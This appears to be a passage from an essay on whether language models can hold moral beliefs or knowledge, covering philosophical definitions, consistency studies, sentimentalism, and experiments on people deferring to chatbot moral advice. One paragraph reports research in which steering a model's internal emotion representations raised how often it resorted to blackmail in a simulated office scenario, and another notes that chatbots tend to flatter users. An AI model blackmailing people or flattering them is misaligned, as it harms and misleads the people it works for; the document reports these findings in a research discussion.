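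Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translate five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model might meet.

| What knowledge is | What this would mean for a model |
|---|---|
| True belief within a consistent system of beliefs | It is confident of a true claim and of everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | It is confident of a true claim, and there is some explanation or rationale for its confidence |
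| A basic state that philosophers can't analyse into belief plus something else | The claim is in its store of knowledge, if it has one |
| True belief that results from intellectual virtue | It is confident of a true claim, and only truthfulness led it there |
| Belief that helps someone predict correctly | It probably gets both the claim and the relevant consequences right |

Confidence here means favouring a claim over its alternatives. Researchers have often credited a model with knowing a fact if it completed one sentence correctly, such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model might complete that sentence with "Berlin" and then answer "Hamburg" when the prompt is worded differently. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two professions preferred different definitions of knowledge.

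Some philosophers think that none of this amounts to belief, because a model has no mental states. Bell assumes this about current systems, though he notes that others disagree. Functionalists identify a belief by what it does, not by what it is made of, so on their view a network could have beliefs if its states played the right role. It would have to give the same answer when a question is reworded, and its answers would have to fit with each other and with what it does. Requiring it to believe everything that follows from its beliefs would be too strict, since no person does.

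Older models did poorly by this standard. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's research group, describes a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The strength of the models' support for abstract moral values explained only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their judgements of particular cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people, who weren't very consistent either. Another study tested leading models on dilemmas in which both options were defensible, such as truth against loyalty. The models gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60 to 80 percent of the time.

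It is also unclear who would hold the beliefs. A network that has only been pretrained can continue a torturer's memoir as readily as a victim's. Lazar reports that in the experiment testing whether models' choices follow the strength of the reasons, GLM 4.5 Base, which lacks the later training, scored only 10 percent for consistency, far below the best models. He suspects that pretraining produces a mixture of countless possible characters and that later training makes one of them dominant. If he is right, any moral beliefs belong to that character, and they may become less stable on subjects far from those covered in later training.

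The functionalist approach seems the most useful, because it allows that a model may believe some moral claims and not others. A leading model may well believe that it is wrong to hurt a burn patient to save time, if it gives that answer however the question is worded and draws the obvious consequences. If rewording the question reverses its verdict on a claim, it can hardly be said to believe that claim.

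### Support from text that contains moral error

Lazar asks why models learn good moral reasoning from text that also contains so much bad reasoning. Part of the answer may be that mistakes cancel out. If 101 writers judge a case independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time.

Researchers asked seven models to judge more than 10,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people vote on who was in the wrong. According to MINT Lab, Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79 percent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the poster in 87 percent. Yet the models' combined verdicts came close to the human consensus.

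By the same arithmetic, if a shared prejudice lowers each writer's chance of being right to 40 percent, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time, and adding writers with the same prejudice raises that figure. A model trained only on the writings of a homophobic society could match that society's consensus perfectly and still be wrong about the two men kissing in the park.

The choice of training text matters too. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study in which models trained in English stressed personal autonomy, while models trained in Chinese gave priority to family and social cohesion. If a model would have reached the opposite verdict after training on other documents, even a true verdict looks like luck. But people's moral beliefs also depend on where they grew up, and few philosophers conclude from this that nobody has moral knowledge. People can sometimes correct what they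 were taught when a feeling clashes with it, as Fred did when he watched *Roots*. A model without feelings can't correct itself this way, though its training text includes the objections of people who did.

Later training gives some of these voices more weight than others, so a model's verdicts also depend on the judgement of its developers and raters. It is hard to check how well they have chosen. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities and found that 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as crowd votes or expert opinion. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. *Beyond Verdicts* argues that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct answer to compare with. McGrath raises a similar difficulty about finding moral experts.

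A model also can't usually identify which documents shaped its answer, or how many did, even when it can list reasons why a treatment is cruel. Agnes, by contrast, can count the books that call the treatment cruel and notice that two of them share an author. But people forget their sources too. Fierro and colleagues mention methods for tracing a model's answer back to its training data, though researchers don't agree on what should count as a justification.

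So a model's verdict has good support when almost everyone who writes about a practice condemns it, including the people it harmed. On a question like eating meat, the model is in much the same position as Eleanor, who could easily have asked a friend with the opposite view.

### What a model means by "wrong"

A waiter who doesn't keep kosher can tell a guest which dishes are "unclean" without thinking anything is wrong with them. R. M. Hare thought that amoralists use moral words in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes an amoralist as someone apparently rational who seems to make moral judgements but remains completely indifferent. Hare said that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call wrong.

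Many sentimentalists would say the same of the Martian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for this in its entry on sentimentalism:

1. Anyone who judges that an act is wrong has at least some motivation not to do it, though other motives may be stronger.
2. Beliefs about how things are don't motivate anyone by themselves.
3. So a moral judgement consists at least partly of something other than such a belief, such as a feeling or a desire.

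If this is right, a model with no feelings or desires can report that people condemn cruelty but can't condemn it. That may be true of a model that has only been pretrained. Some of the word-rating tests even called for reports of this kind.

Sentimentalists needn't say this about every model. Few now look for a special moral feeling. Simon Blackburn, for instance, identifies disapproval by its role in a person's psychology. Someone who disapproves of pollution wants not to pollute, likes it when others feel the same and would prefer not to lose this attitude. A model that refuses to help with cruelty, criticises people who do help and resists attempts to persuade it otherwise might have a state with a similar role.

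Roderick Firth held that to judge an act wrong is to believe that any ideal observer, fully informed and impartial, would react to it in a certain way. The Martian could believe that without having the reaction. Edward Westermarck's standard is harder to meet. He accepted that people often just apply a general rule, but he thought they accept the rule because of an emotion of their own. A model's rules may also come from emotions, but those emotions belonged to the people who wrote its training text.

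Philosophers who think that moral beliefs are ordinary beliefs have a simpler view of the amoralist, which is that he believes stealing is wrong and doesn't care. On this view, the depressed doctor can also still believe that she ought not to neglect her patients. If these philosophers are right, a model that has any beliefs at all could have moral beliefs too.

Joshua May supports this kind of view with evidence from psychology. He argues that people usually reach moral judgements by fast, unconscious reasoning about things like whether someone meant to cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people condemn much the same things that make them angry anyway, which would be a strange coincidence if reasoning alone produced their judgements.

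Lazar asks whether a morally competent system without feelings would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. A model that condemned cruelty without anger would count against the view that every judge needs feelings, but not against the view that feelings explain why people condemn cruelty in the first place, because the model would have learned from people who had those feelings.

The disagreement may also be partly about what "belief" means. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* argues that people ordinarily use the word in two senses. Someone has a thin belief if he takes a claim to be true, and a thick belief if he also cares about it. The amoralist, and perhaps a model, could then have only thin beliefs about right and wrong.

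All this assumes that models have nothing like emotions. Anthropic's researchers found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", the model resorted to blackmail in 72 percent of runs of a simulated office scenario, up from 22 percent. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, reply that these representations look more like learned concepts than emotions, since they don't narrow attention or speed up decisions as fear does. But if such states drove a model's moral verdicts, it would be harder to say that the model uses "wrong" only in inverted commas.

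### Moral performance and moral competence

By Hills's definition, someone who understands why the nurse did wrong can explain why and can judge the impatient dentist, and also believes that the nurse's act was wrong *because* of the needless pain. A model's fluent explanations don't establish that it has this belief.

Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues draw a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Ron performs well when he spares Tamara, but he does so because of his rabbi's ruling, not because of anything about her.

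Haas and colleagues think that existing tests mostly measure performance, because models have already been trained on the standard moral questions and a great deal of commentary on them. They propose testing models on unfamiliar cases that resemble familiar ones only on the surface. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son will be raising his own half-sibling, which sounds like incest, but no relatives have slept together. A model that objected to this as incest would probably be reacting to the resemblance. Since the example has appeared in *Nature* and in the press, newer models may have been trained on it too.

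They also recommend repeating each case with different wording and different details. In one study, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. A model's verdict on a man who lies to his wife should change if the lie is about her surprise party, but not if he tells it on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Because customs vary, some tests may have to be specific to a culture.

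May doesn't think current systems are morally competent. Lazar is increasingly confident that they can recognise and understand the reasons in particular cases, though he doesn't claim that they reliably act on those reasons. May and Lazar disagree partly about whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

There is some evidence that the reasons models give for their moral answers often aren't the reasons that led to them. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study that gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. The same may be true of people. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that most human moral reasoning defends a gut reaction the person has already had, but few would conclude from this that people never understand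 why anything is wrong.

Models appear to have many of the abilities on Hills's list, at least for the kinds of case they have read about, but nobody seems to have shown yet whether the relevant reasons produce their answers. The tests so far are poorly suited to showing this. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which later models may have seen in training, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

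### People who take a model's moral word

People already ask chatbots for moral advice, so it matters how they respond to it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in Britain. In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. Participants also read four sentences of advice, either selfish or altruistic. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a philosopher.

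People who got selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points more selfishly, on a 100-point scale, than people who got altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot, but his advice influenced them no more than the chatbot's did.

In the second study, 490 people first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave some of them sensible answers and others absurd ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. It then gave everyone normal advice about a dilemma they had already answered. People who had seen the absurd answers trusted AdviceAI much less than the others did, but its advice changed their minds just as much.

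The third study tested whether reasons made a difference. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price. Without reasons, the advice moved people about 7 points towards selfishness. Good reasons had no detectable further effect, while ridiculous ones moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it seems good enough.

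That conclusion may be a little too strong. The advice without reasons restated the dilemma, including the two prices, and an extra $100 is an obvious reason to sell online. Some participants may have supplied this reason themselves, which would make their reliance on the advice indirect in Fletcher's sense. The study could also have missed a small effect of good reasons. But the second study's result is hard to dismiss, because people ignored a very bad track record they had seen a few minutes earlier.

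People can learn from a model's moral advice only if the model has a track record. Bell lists as an open question whether AI output can give people new knowledge or only pass on existing knowledge. If a speaker can pass on only what he knows, and a model knows nothing, then nobody can get moral knowledge by taking its word. They could still use its answers as evidence, just as people learn the time from a clock, but they would need some reason to think the model reliable on that sort of question. Someone who follows AdviceAI after the potted plants would do the right thing only by luck.

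Bell suggests reasoning about a model as if it were a human speaker while keeping the differences in mind. One difference he mentions is that chatbots tend to flatter their users. This would make a chatbot a poor choice for Sliwa's engaged couple, who want advice because they suspect their own interests are misleading them.

Another difference is that a single model can advise millions of people. If twenty friends independently tell Martin that he should forgive somebody, he has a good deal of evidence. But if all twenty got their answer from the same chatbot, he has roughly one opinion, and he may have no way of knowing that. Fileva's worry about communities that leave their moral thinking to a few people would then apply on a much larger scale.

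A model's moral answers are also at least second-hand. When Peter's housemates called a man sexist, he could ask what they had noticed, and they could recall what the man had said to them and how it had felt. A hospital manager who asks a model whether a quicker way of changing dressings is cruel can ask for more detail, but the model has no experience of a dressing change to recall. She would do better to ask it which patients have written about the procedure, and then read their accounts.
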